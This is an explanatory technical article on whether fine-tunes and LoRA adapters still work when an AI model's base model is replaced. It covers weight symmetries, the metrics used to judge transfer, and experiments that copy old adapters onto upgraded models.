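# Whether fine-tunes and learned skills carry over to new AI models

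## What a fine-tune stores and what a model upgrade changes

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model, called the base model, on a narrower task, such as tagging films or answering customers in a company's house style. The specialised model, or the set of changes that produced it, is called a fine-tune. Those changes are to the numbers inside one particular base model, and developers keep replacing base models with better ones. Portability is the extent to which a skill learned on one base model works on another without fresh training.

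Under iOS 26, for example, Apple let app developers specialise the language model that runs on the iPhone. A developer collected pairs of prompts and good responses, used them to train a small add-on file called an adapter, and put the file on a server for customers' phones to download. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, a simple task takes 100 to 1,000 examples and a complex one 5,000 or more. Each version of Apple's training toolkit matches one version of the phone's model, so a developer has to train a separate adapter for every version in use.

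In 2026 Apple moved its devices to a new generation of models, one with 3 billion parameters and another, for its most capable hardware, with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. In *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026), an Apple engineer described the on-device model as "rebuilt from the ground up". In a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps depended on adapters asked whether a toolkit for the new system would follow, and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of OS 27. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, dates the public release to 14 September 2026.

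That developer still has the old adapter and the examples used to train it, and the toolkit included the old base model's files. Whether any of these is useful with a new base model depends on what the adapter file contains.

### Weights, activations and the adapter file

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of values and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward part transforms each token's list separately. Both parts work mostly by multiplying the lists by large tables of numbers.

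The numbers in those tables are the weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from one sentence to the next. Each sentence produces its own hidden activations, which are the values that pass through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activations into a probability for each token in the vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token over a vast amount of general text. Full fine-tuning starts from these weights and adjusts all of them slightly by training on examples of the task. The weight update is the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. It contains one number for each weight in the model, the amount by which that weight changed, so it is meaningful only in combination with the original weights.

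A full update is awkward to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the compact form that most adapters now take, low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a weight table W as it is and trains two thin tables, A and B, beside it. If x is the list of activations that enters the table, the output becomes

y = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

The term Wx is what the base model would produce without the fine-tune. The table A reduces x to r numbers, where r, the rank, is small (often 4 to 16), and B expands them back to the width the next step needs. The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model.

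The saving is large because a thin table has few entries. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used as their example, a square table 12,288 numbers wide has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have about 98,000 between them. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moving a user's adapter onto a phone's new base model. It uses rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A complete adapter has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 MB, while the base model has 1.7 billion parameters.

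The adapter stores the skill as corrections to one set of tables and contains no description of the task. The correction B(Ax) depends on x, the output of the layers below, and it is useful only if the layers above respond to it as they did during training.

Identical copies of a model meet both conditions. They have the same W in every layer, so the same sentence produces the same activations, and the same A and B produce the same corrected output. When one copy learns a skill, the others can therefore use it as soon as they receive the file, and sending 35 MB takes a few seconds on a fast home connection. A server can also switch skills in place by subtracting one BA from the weights and adding another. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 specialised versions of GPT-3 would fill about 35 TB as separate full models, but about 354 GB as one shared base with 100 adapters, almost all of it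 the base.

Apple's arrangement relied on the same property. Every phone on a given system version had the same model, so a developer could train an adapter once for every customer on that version. Each adapter was about 160 MB.

### How far apart two base models can be

Developers use "upgrade" for changes of very different sizes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, mentions better data, longer training, larger vocabularies and new architectures among the reasons for replacing a base model. Four cases, ordered by how much the new base differs from the old one, cover most of what happens to an adapter.

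The mildest upgrade is a refresh, in which the developer keeps the architecture and vocabulary and trains the weights somewhat further. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a refresh of Qwen3-4B. Every table has the same shape, so the old adapter loads without an error. This shows that the shapes match, but the values in W have changed, and the activations have changed with them.

Long continued pretraining also keeps every weight matrix the same shape, but it uses so much new text that the weights may change much more than in a refresh, though there is no clear line between the two. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested adapters made for Meta's LLaMA3.1-8B on several versions of the model, each trained further in a different way. Every version did worse with the old adapter than the original model had, and how much worse depended on the kind of further training.

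A new generation within a model family changes the model's structure. *LoRASuite* (2025), a method for carrying adapters across upgrades, handles six possible differences between versions: vocabulary size, the width of the activations, the inner width of the feed-forward part, the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parallel units within the attention part) and the type of attention. The step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B changed several of these at once. The number of layers fell from 28 to 24, so the corrections for four layers have no matching layers in the new model. The vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000 and was renumbered, so the same word may have a different number in each model.

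The most awkward change for an adapter is that 18 of the 24 new layers use linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with earlier ones using three tables (query, key and value), and adapters commonly attach to these. Linear attention instead carries forward a running summary, and its layers do not have the same three tables. The feed-forward tables keep their shape in this upgrade, but they are now part of a different network.

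The figures below come from the model configurations that Chen and colleagues compiled.

| Upgrade | Layers | Ordinary / linear attention layers | Vocabulary | Does the old adapter load? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 → 36 | 36 / 0 → 36 / 0 | 151,936 → 151,936 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini | 32 → 32 | 32 / 0 → 32 / 0 | 32,064 → 200,064 | Only in part |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | 28 → 24 | 28 / 0 → 6 / 18 | 151,936 → 248,320 | No |
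| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | 36 → 32 | 36 / 0 → 8 / 24 | 151,936 → 248,320 | No |

A change of model generation can look small. Between generations of its Phi models, Microsoft kept the same layer count and width but reorganised the attention heads, and only some of the old adapter's tables have a counterpart of the same shape in the new model.

A model upgrade changes the most when it crosses families, as when a company moves from a Qwen model to Google's Gemma-3-4B. The tokenizer, the architecture and the training data then all come from a different developer, and the two sets of weights don't derive from a shared earlier model. In practice, a change of family can be hard to distinguish from a change of generation, because a brand name is a poor guide to what a developer kept. A new version may share its predecessor's name and parameter count (Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion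 parameters, as the previous one did) and still be incompatible with the old fine-tune file.

### Ways for a skill to cross

A fine-tune or learned skill can be carried over to a new base model in several ways. Direct copying loads the old adapter unchanged onto the new base. Adapter conversion computes an adapter for the new base from the old adapter or from a model-independent representation of the task. Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs. Data replay trains the new base on the stored examples or practice environments used to train the old one. A skill can also be stored outside the weights, as instructions, code or notes that are given to the new model as text.

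Distillation and data replay resemble each other, since both involve a training run on the new base, but they draw on different things. Replay needs the original examples with their correct answers and has no use for the old model. Distillation needs the old model in working order, as the "teacher", and a supply of inputs, but nobody has to have kept the answers. The usual training target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for each possible output i:

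KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(i) · log( p_T(i) / p_S(i) )

Here p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is that of the new model, the "student". The sum is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The probabilities can convey more than a stored answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a film that a user might tag either "dark comedy" or "violence". A stored label records one of the two, while the teacher might assign 60% to one and 35% to the other, and the student learns to match both probabilities. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, which replay from correct answers avoids.

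### Measuring what survives

Suppose a company has moved a skill by one of these routes and wants to know how much of it arrived. The answer depends heavily on the yardstick. Two of the usual ones compare the result with what fresh training on the new base would have achieved:

retention = (accuracy after transfer) / (accuracy of an adapter trained on the new base)

recovered lift = (accuracy after transfer − accuracy of the bare new base) / (accuracy of an adapter trained on the new base − accuracy of the bare new base)

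Ramp Labs, the research group of the payments company Ramp, gives an example in *PorTAL*, its method for porting skills between models. On 14 multiple-choice tasks, the bare Qwen3-8B averaged 0.667, and adapters trained on it from scratch averaged 0.795. Adapters that Ramp Labs converted from another model with an existing method, Cross-LoRA, averaged 0.685. Retention is therefore 0.685 / 0.795, or 86%, and recovered lift is (0.685 − 0.667) / (0.795 − 0.667), or 14%.

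Nearly all of the 86% retention is general ability that the new model already had, because the base model with no adapter retains 84% (0.667 / 0.795). Ramp Labs ran the same 14 tasks on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where training adapters raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.765. A company using that specialised 4B model would have done better to keep it than to upgrade to the 8B model with converted adapters, which averaged 0.685.

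Retention overstates a method's success most when the new base model is already good at the task. Ramp Labs points out that earlier papers on adapter transfer, which report retention, used tasks where a trained adapter added only about one percentage point, so nearly any method would score close to 100%. Ramp Labs has an interest in this argument, because its own method beats its rivals by the widest margin on recovered lift, but the arithmetic is still correct.

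Recovered lift is also unreliable when training an adapter adds little accuracy. If the gain is only one percentage point, the denominator is 0.01, so a difference of 0.004 between training runs (about what Ramp Labs saw for its trained adapters on the 8B model) shifts the result by 40 percentage points. The measure is informative only where training produced a real gain, and it is best read next to the raw accuracies.

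Both ratios are also averages, and neither involves the old model's answers. A user of the old system may care more about whether things that used to work still do than about the average. The negative flip rate measures this as the share of items the old model answered correctly that the upgraded model gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues copied users' film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to an updated version of the model. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. At those rates, the old model would tag 589 of 1,000 films correctly. The updated model would get about 135 of those wrong and correct about 62 old mistakes. The drop in accuracy shows only the net loss of 73.

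The two papers define the flip rate differently, so their figures are not comparable without conversion. Echterhoff and colleagues divide the number of flips by all the items in the test, not only those the old model got right, which gives a rate of about 14% for the same 135 films. Zero is not a realistic target under either definition. When Chen and colleagues retrained the adapters on the refreshed model from the users' own labels, average accuracy ended within a point of the old level, but 17% of the old model's correct answers still turned wrong.

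## Why a weight update is tied to the model it was trained on

An adapter can have the right shape for a new base model and still make it worse. The same edit, such as adding 1 to the weight in row 1, column 1 of a table, can affect two models differently, because that weight may have a different role in each. This can happen even when the two models give identical answers to every question.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how. Model A takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and passes them to two hidden units. Unit 1 has the weights (1, 0), so it computes x1, and unit 2 has the weights (0, 2), so it computes 2·x2. The output multiplies unit 1 by 1 and unit 2 by 3 and adds the results:

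y = 1·(x1) + 3·(2·x2) = x1 + 6·x2

Model B has the same two units in the opposite order. Its unit 1 has the weights (0, 2) and an output weight of 3, and its unit 2 has (1, 0) and an output weight of 1. Model B also computes y = x1 + 6·x2.

Suppose fine-tuning Model A adds 1 to the first entry of row 1. The row becomes (2, 0), and A now computes 2·x1 + 6·x2. The same edit to Model B changes its row 1 from (0, 2) to (1, 2). B's output multiplies that row by 3, so B computes 4·x1 + 6·x2. The edit adds one extra x1 to A's output but three to B's. The right edit for B is to add 1 to the first entry of row 2, and finding that edit requires comparing the two models.

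### How many ways there are to write one model

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves the function it computes the same. The simplest is reordering the hidden units, which *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes for the feed-forward parts of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The attention parts have more symmetries. Each attention head compares two tokens by the product q·k of a query vector and a key vector, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If a matrix R rotates every query and every key in the same way, the scores do not change:

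(Rq)·(Rk) = q·k

A model with the tables RW_Q and RW_K therefore behaves exactly like one with W_Q and W_K. An adapter's correction BA to the query table would have to become RBA on the rotated model, so copying BA unchanged adds the correction in the wrong directions. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), the heads can also come in any order, and many transformations more general than rotations cancel out inside each head. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, add that the activations passing from layer to layer can be rotated as a whole, as long as every table that reads or writes them compensates. Some model designs allow fewer of these changes, for example because of how they encode word order.

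Even tiny models have many equivalent forms. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 from reordering alone for one attention layer with two heads of width four. Each head can order its four query-and-key coordinates in 24 ways and its four value coordinates in 24 ways, giving 576 arrangements per head and 576² for the pair, and swapping the heads doubles the total.

Conversely, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), two attention settings that compute the same function differ only by these symmetries, outside a negligible set of weights. So in principle, the differences between exact equivalents can be fully recovered. Two models from separate training runs are not exact equivalents, however, and their owner has to deal with different labels and different contents at once.

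(LoRA has a harmless ambiguity of its own. As Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out, infinitely many pairs of thin tables B and A multiply to the same update, so researchers compare the product BA rather than the two factors.)

### What updates for the same task have in common

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, used these symmetries to predict how similar two updates will be when they teach the same task to different base models, which they call backbones. They string all the entries of an adapter's BA tables into one long list τ and compare two lists by their cosine:

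C = (τ_i · τ_j) / (|τ_i| |τ_j|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have no direction in common.

The prediction needs two assumptions. The first, equivariant adaptation, is that relabelling a model's coordinates before fine-tuning gives the same update as relabelling the update afterwards. Kawamoto and colleagues prove this for reorderings and sign flips under AdamW, a standard training algorithm, provided the random choices in training match. The proof does not extend to arbitrary rotations, because AdamW scales each coordinate separately. The second assumption, independent and uniform orientations, is that each model has its coordinates in a random order with random signs, separately for each head, and that no model's arrangement depends on another's.

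Given both assumptions, the expected cosine is zero, and its expected square has a ceiling:

E[C²] ≤ Σ_b w_{i,b} · w_{j,b} / d_b

Here b indexes blocks, where a block is the part of an update that belongs to one head in one adapted table. The width of the head is d_b, and w_{i,b} is the share of update i's squared length that lies in block b. The random signs make positive and negative products cancel on average. The random order pairs each row of one update with an arbitrary row of the other, so what remains after cancelling shrinks as heads get wider and as the update spreads over more independent blocks. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and adapters on two tables has 288 blocks, each of width 64 in this example. If the update spreads evenly over them, the typical cosine is at most 1/√(288 × 64), or about 0.0074, and this bound is higher if the spread is uneven.

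Kawamoto and colleagues checked this on seven CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The models have the same architecture but learned from different collections of web images. For each model, the researchers trained three adapters on each of eight image-classification tasks, 168 adapters in total.

| Pair of adapters | Average size of the cosine |
|---|---|
| Same base, same task, separate training runs | 0.424 |
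| Same base, different tasks | 0.0145 |
| Different bases, same task | 0.0007 |
| Random updates of matching size | 0.0003 |

An adapter is thus about twenty times more similar to an adapter for a different task on the same base than to one for the same task on a different base. The cosines were enough to identify the base of each of the 168 adapters, even when it was compared only with adapters for other tasks.

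The argument depends most on the second assumption, which does not follow from symmetry alone. Symmetry guarantees that a shuffled model would work equally well, but not that pretraining shuffles models at random. According to Kawamoto and colleagues, the assumption would hold if the models started from independently drawn random weights and pretraining treated all labels alike. Two descendants of one checkpoint do not meet these conditions, because they inherited their labels from it. The experiment also covered only image models of a single architecture.

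A small cosine is weak evidence on its own, since any two unrelated lists of 14 million numbers are nearly perpendicular. A better test is whether one model's update is useful on another, and *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) reports this test on the same seven models. The models averaged 59.85% accuracy without an adapter and 90.34% with their own. With the sum of the other six models' adapters instead, they averaged 59.91%, a gain of 0.06 points compared with about 30 from their own adapters. With the sum of all seven, they averaged 90.06%, so adding the six foreign adapters lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points.

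The same paper contains the best evidence that this is not a law. Watanabe and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all seven models at once, and it averaged 89.34% at the same rank as the individual adapters. So an update that works for all seven models exists, but ordinary fine-tuning misses it because nothing in training on one model favors it. This doesn't help someone who already has an adapter for one model, and Watanabe and colleagues note that adding another model would require more joint training.

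### Why close relatives can share an update

A refresh continues training from the old weights, so the units keep their labels. Unit 1 most likely still does something similar to what it did before. The remaining question is how far the weights have drifted, and a standard approximation from calculus gives a rough answer.

Write θ for the old base, τ for the fine-tune's update and Δ for the change that the refresh made. Copying the old adapter produces a model with the weights θ + Δ + τ. Let L be the loss on the task, a measure of error that training tries to lower. If τ is small,

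L(θ + Δ + τ) ≈ L(θ + Δ) + g′·τ

where g′ is the gradient of the loss at the refreshed base, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The old update still helps if g′·τ is negative, that is, if it still points downhill. It pointed downhill on the old base: Kawamoto and colleagues show, in a simplified model of training that keeps the gradient g fixed, that every run produces an update with g·τ below zero. So the copied adapter keeps helping until the refresh has turned the gradient too far.

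*Learning What to Predict* (2026) tested the same kind of first-order estimate in continued pretraining. The predicted and actual improvements on maths word problems after a single training step had a correlation of 0.657. That is good enough to choose between training signals, but a fine-tune takes many steps, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their starting point.

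The same copied model can also be reached from the other side, by starting with the fine-tuned model θ + τ and treating the refresh as a disturbance. If fine-tuning had reached a minimum of the task loss, the gradient there is zero and the first-order term disappears. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) works this out for networks that learn one task after another. With H for the curvature of the loss (its table of second derivatives), the damage is about

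½ · Δᵀ H Δ

A refresh half as large in the same direction does a quarter of the damage. Direction also matters, because a small change in a direction where the loss is steep does more damage than a large change in a direction where it is flat. This may be why, among the further-trained LLaMA models that *ReLoRA* tested, the old adapter did best on the one trained longest, whose training had ended on news articles. The old adapter still beat the bare model on all four versions.

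Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, made a different argument for copying. They compared the old adapter with a new one trained on the updated base and found that, on four tasks, the model's weights were 79 to 194 times larger than the difference between the two. But the model's weights are the wrong comparison, because fine-tunes are themselves tiny changes to those weights. A difference can be negligible beside the whole model and still be as large as the fine-tune itself.

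Shared ancestry also explains why fine-tunes of one base can be combined. In their 2023 work on task arithmetic, Ilharco and colleagues treated a fine-tune's weight update as a "task vector" that can be added to others to combine skills. Watanabe and colleagues note that such methods generally assume all the updates come from the same base. Copying an adapter onto a refreshed model likewise adds two updates to the original base, the refresh Δ and the adapter.

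### How much of a fine-tune is new ability

Symmetry explains why an adapter's weights don't transfer, but the adapter may hold less information than its size suggests. If fine-tuning only brought out an ability the base model already had, the next base model probably has it too, so little needs to be transferred.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for 18 language models from seven families on 17 tasks, mostly question answering and text classification. They split what each adapter adds to the activations into its average over all inputs, which is a constant vector, and the remainder, which varies with the input. With only the constant part, the models kept 85% of the adapter's gain.

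Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant part directly. Their shift adapter has one vector b per layer, which it adds to the activations h of every token:

h → h + b

Average accuracy was 0.620 for the bare models, 0.745 with the rank-8 LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million. The argument from this result is that the base model must already have been able to answer the questions. The shift adapter adds the same vector for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen base model.

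Several of the paper's own results complicate that reading. When Gröger and colleagues removed the constant part and left only the varying part, the models kept 61% of the gain, so either part alone can produce most of it. Full fine-tuning scored 0.718, below the shift adapter, even though it can change every weight and the shift adapter adds only one vector per layer. That should happen only if the tasks gave full fine-tuning little to learn or the training set-up did not suit it. Either would make the shift adapter look better than it would on harder skills.

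Arbitrary rules are a stricter test, because pretraining cannot have taught them. Gröger and colleagues tested a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, and on these the constant part of a LoRA kept 74% of the gain, the lowest share of any category. Yet a shift adapter trained on the same rules did as well as a LoRA, so a constant vector can evidently store some new information, and its success on a task does not by itself prove that the base model already had the skill. Gröger and colleagues count a skill as already present if the constant vector also works on questions outside the training data, and as memorised if it works only on the training questions.

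OLMo-2-7B, an open model, has public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, so researchers can test adapters on versions that still lack an ability. After 9 billion tokens of text, a LoRA could make the model write in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a shift adapter managed 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41. The LoRA must have taught the earlier checkpoint something it did not yet have in usable form, so low-rank adapters can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

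After an upgrade, a fine-tune that makes a model answer in a fixed format, or apply knowledge it already has, may need only an equivalent adjustment to the new base model. But if the fine-tune stores a company's product codes, those have to be transferred too, because the new model won't have learned them from general training.

### Whether separate models learn the same thing

Even a skill that amounts to a single direction is defined in the old model's coordinates. It can transfer without new training only if the new model has a matching direction and someone can find it. Such a transfer may be possible if separately trained models learn much the same things but represent them in different coordinates, because a translation between them would then exist.

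Li and Shen provide some of the best evidence for this from model weights. They blended pairs of independently trained models with the same architecture by averaging their corresponding weights in varying proportions, and measured the loss along the path from one model to the other. Researchers call two models linearly mode connected when the loss stays low along the whole path. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two originals. For Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, the barrier was 4.60. Since the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, the worst blend typically gave that token about a hundredth of the probability the originals did.

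Li and Shen then used the symmetries to rewrite both models in equivalent forms, adjusting the rewriting on sample text until the blends worked. The barrier fell to 0.23, which leaves the correct token about four fifths of its probability. Most of the apparent distance between these models therefore came from different but equivalent ways of writing the weights. But a method that needs less computation, matching weights by similarity without using text, left the barrier at 4.75, and even after the full procedure OLMo-7B had a much higher barrier than a Pythia model of similar size. The full procedure also needs matching architectures, dimensions and vocabularies, and a new model generation usually changes at least one of these. Li and Shen were also merging whole models, not moving fine-tunes.

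Different architectures can only be compared through their activations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 what they called the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. One way to look for such similarity is model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another through a small trained connector and checks whether the hybrid works. Another is to run the same texts through both models and fit a map T that turns the old model's activations into the new one's. If such maps were exact and reversible, converting an update ΔW would be simple algebra:

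ΔW′ = T_out · ΔW · T_in⁻¹

T_in translates the activations that enter the table, and T_out translates the ones that leave it. In the toy example, T_in changes nothing and T_out swaps the two units, which moves the edit from row 1 to row 2, the correct row for Model B. Converting adapters by aligning subspaces involves searching for maps like these.

There are good reasons to doubt that a weight update will carry over even when two models seem to have similar activations. A hybrid stitched together from two models may work because the connector between them has learned part of the task itself. A map from one model's activations to the other's can fit well on average and still miss the correction that carries the skill, since that correction is only a small part of the activations the map was fitted to. Similarity measures mostly compare how representations are arranged relative to each other.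 Two models may both place "answer in French" close to "answer in Spanish" and far from "answer as a pirate", yet use quite different directions for all three. This kind of similarity doesn't support copying an update directly, though it does make a translation more likely to exist.

Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter for each of 75 behaviours, such as languages, personas and output formats, on 14 models, and compared how the models arranged the behaviours. To control for chance agreement, they shuffled the behaviours' names in one model of each pair and scored the pair again. The unshuffled pairs always scored higher. Between models of different families, the rank order of the angles between behaviours agreed by 0.64 on average, where 1 would be identical, and more capable pairs agreed more. A second measure, based on shared nearest neighbours, also rose with capability, but a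 third, which compares the arrangements while ignoring differences in rotation and scale, did not.

An imperfect translation can still be useful. When Gröger and colleagues rotated a trained shift away from its learned direction, it kept at least 90% of its gain up to 34 degrees and half of it up to 50 degrees. Those limits fell to 13 and 26 degrees when they rotated one personality trait's shift towards another's, so an error towards a neighbouring skill reduces the gain more than an error in an arbitrary direction. They chose the 75 behaviours because all 14 models could already produce them. The agreement they found therefore covers skills that a new base model would probably have anyway, but not the private facts and arbitrary rules that only the old fine-tune contains.

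## Experiments that copy an old adapter onto a newer model

Copying an old adapter takes the least computation of any way to carry a skill over, because it requires no training. Khan and colleagues compared copying with retraining on SST-2, a task of labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Merging an old adapter into Mistral-7B, an open model, took about 30 seconds of processor time and 29 GB of memory. Training a new adapter took about 41 hours of processor time and 351 GB. Some providers run thousands of adapters and, without copying, would have to train a new version of each one at every upgrade.

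Copying also needs no training data. In 2024, Khan and colleagues proposed it for users such as hospitals, which may no longer be allowed to use the patient records they fine-tuned on when the next base model comes out. Such users could add the old adapter to each new version of the model as a patch.

### The argument for treating an adapter as a patch

As before, let θ be the old base, Δ the change made by the upgrade and τ the old adapter's update. Let τ′ be the update that a user would get by training a new adapter on the upgraded base. Then

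θ + Δ + τ′ = (θ + Δ + τ) + (τ′ − τ)

The left side is the model the user wants, the first bracket on the right is the model that copying produces, and the last bracket is the error. Khan and colleagues argued that the error is negligible because both adapters have low rank, while the base model's weight tables have full rank.

Rank is the number of independent directions in which a table acts, and it doesn't limit the table's size. A table whose only non-zero entry is 1,000 has rank one but is far larger than a full-rank table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on the accompanying measurements, which give the error's size relative to the whole model rather than to the fine-tune.

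Copying an old adapter can work even if the error term τ′ − τ is large. When Kawamoto and colleagues trained two adapters for the same task on the same image model, the cosine between them averaged 0.424. Both adapters work, but if two such updates have equal length, the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.424), or about 1.07 times the length of either one. The size of τ′ − τ is therefore a poor guide to whether an old adapter still works, and the case for copying has to rest on measured accuracy.

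### Simulated upgrades

Khan and colleagues made their own upgrades by further training a released model for four passes over a dataset of instructions and answers, usually OpenOrca. In most tests, they did this training with a LoRA of rank 64. The users' fine-tunes were LoRAs of rank 8, trained on the original model and then added unchanged to the upgraded one.

The experiments used seven tasks as the skills. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE and WNLI, whether one sentence follows from another. In WinoGrande, it chooses between two ways to fill a gap in a sentence. SST-2 is the film-review task, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems with numerical answers. The table below gives percentage accuracies for Mistral-7B upgraded with OpenOrca. The last column is calculated from the unrounded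 figures using the recovered-lift formula.

| Task | New base alone | Old base, old adapter | New base, old adapter | New base, new adapter | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.5 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 87% |
| SST-2 | 82.9 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 99% |
| MRPC | 74.8 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 97% |
| RTE | 75.1 | 87.7 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 95% |
| WinoGrande | 75.1 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 91% |
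| WNLI | 57.7 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 104% |
| GSM8K | 15.2 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 132% |

The old adapter recovered at least 87% of the gain from a new adapter every time, which is a strong result for copying. The new adapter added between 3 and 24 points to the upgraded base, so Ramp Labs' complaint about tasks where fine-tuning adds only one point does not apply.

The two values above 100% are for WNLI and GSM8K. Most of the WNLI scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 71, so one question is worth 1.4 points and the old adapter's one-point lead is not meaningful. Its 6.4-point lead on GSM8K is too large to dismiss this way. Khan and colleagues trained the GSM8K adapters for one pass over the examples, compared with three to five for the other tasks. The most likely explanation is that the new adapter fell short of what the upgraded base could learn, which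 would make the recovered lift too high.

They also tried four different instruction collections for the upgrade. The old adapter's accuracy varied across them by less than half a point on BoolQ and by about four points, or three questions, on WNLI. Upgrading with one of them, OpenPlatypus, lowered the bare model's WNLI accuracy from 57.8% to 53.5%, and the copied adapter had its lowest WNLI score on that version. So some of the damage an upgrade does to the base model seems to remain after the adapter is added.

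For three other models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Gemma 2 9B from Google, the copied adapter is compared with the old specialised model, not with a new adapter. Counting Mistral, the copied adapter on the upgraded base scored within one point of the old specialised model in eleven of sixteen combinations of model and task. The largest loss was four points, for Llama 2 on WNLI, a task with two possible answers on which the old adapter had scored only 57.8%. The largest gains were more than five points, for Gemma 2 on WNLI and Llama 3.1 on MRPC.

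### How much the simulated upgrades changed

A rank-64 upgrade is a restricted kind of change. Mistral-7B's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, and in each table the upgrade responds to only 64 directions among them. Write B_u and A_u for the upgrade's two thin tables, and B and A for the user's. The copied model then computes

(W + B_u A_u + BA)x = Wx + B_u(A_u x) + B(Ax)

The adapter's term B(Ax) is the same function of x as before the upgrade. If x has no component along the upgrade's 64 directions, that table's output is unchanged.

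Khan and colleagues tested whether the low-rank restriction explained their results by repeating the Mistral upgrade with every weight free to change. The old adapters still worked, so copying did not depend on the upgrade being low-rank. Their scores across the seven tasks averaged about half a point lower than on the rank-64 version. The biggest drop was 2.8 points on WNLI, or two questions.

However, both versions had the same training text, which consisted of instructions with model answers. Such training mainly changes how a model responds to requests. Continued pretraining may expose a model to far more text, including new subjects, languages and programming code, and this design does not imitate that.

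The simulated upgrades also brought little improvement. A new adapter on the upgraded Mistral scored on average only 0.25 points higher than the old adapter on the old Mistral, so a company with one of these seven tasks would have had almost no reason to upgrade, except perhaps for RTE. Companies usually replace a base model because the new one is much better. A much better model has probably changed more than this one did, so copying an old adapter onto it would probably be harder than in this experiment.

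Copying did worse in the film-tagging test by Chen and colleagues, which used a model update that a developer had actually released, with losses for 18 of 19 users. The skill was different too, so the worse result can't be attributed to the real upgrade alone. Each adapter held one person's taste in tags, learned from fewer than 200 films, and the model had to choose among 15 labels instead of two. A skill like that may be easier to disturb. *ReLoRA* also found losses on ordinary benchmark tasks with further-trained LLaMA models, so the problem is not limited to personal taste.

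Each of Khan and colleagues' tests covered one upgrade, although the purpose of a patch is to outlast several. The curvature estimate from the previous section gives an idea of what to expect. After two upgrades Δ₁ and Δ₂, the damage to the skill is about

½ (Δ₁ + Δ₂)ᵀ H (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

If the second upgrade moves the weights in the same direction and by the same amount as the first, the total damage is four times that of one upgrade. If the two changes are unrelated, the cross terms roughly cancel and the damage doubles. An adapter that loses one point at the first upgrade could therefore have lost two to four points in total after the second, if the changes are small enough for the approximation to hold.

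All of these models are also small, at 4 to 9 billion parameters. Developers of the largest commercial models do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot copy adapters between versions of them, and there is no comparable public evidence on whether an old adapter works better or worse as models get larger.

### Single answers and longer text

Six of the seven tasks in the table have only two possible answers. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, suggests that this matters a great deal. It tested several methods of transferring LoRA adapters between versions of a base model, including copying, simple arithmetic on the weights, and two elaborate conversion schemes, CrossLoRA and ProLoRA. The tasks were ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions, and WMT19, a machine-translation test.

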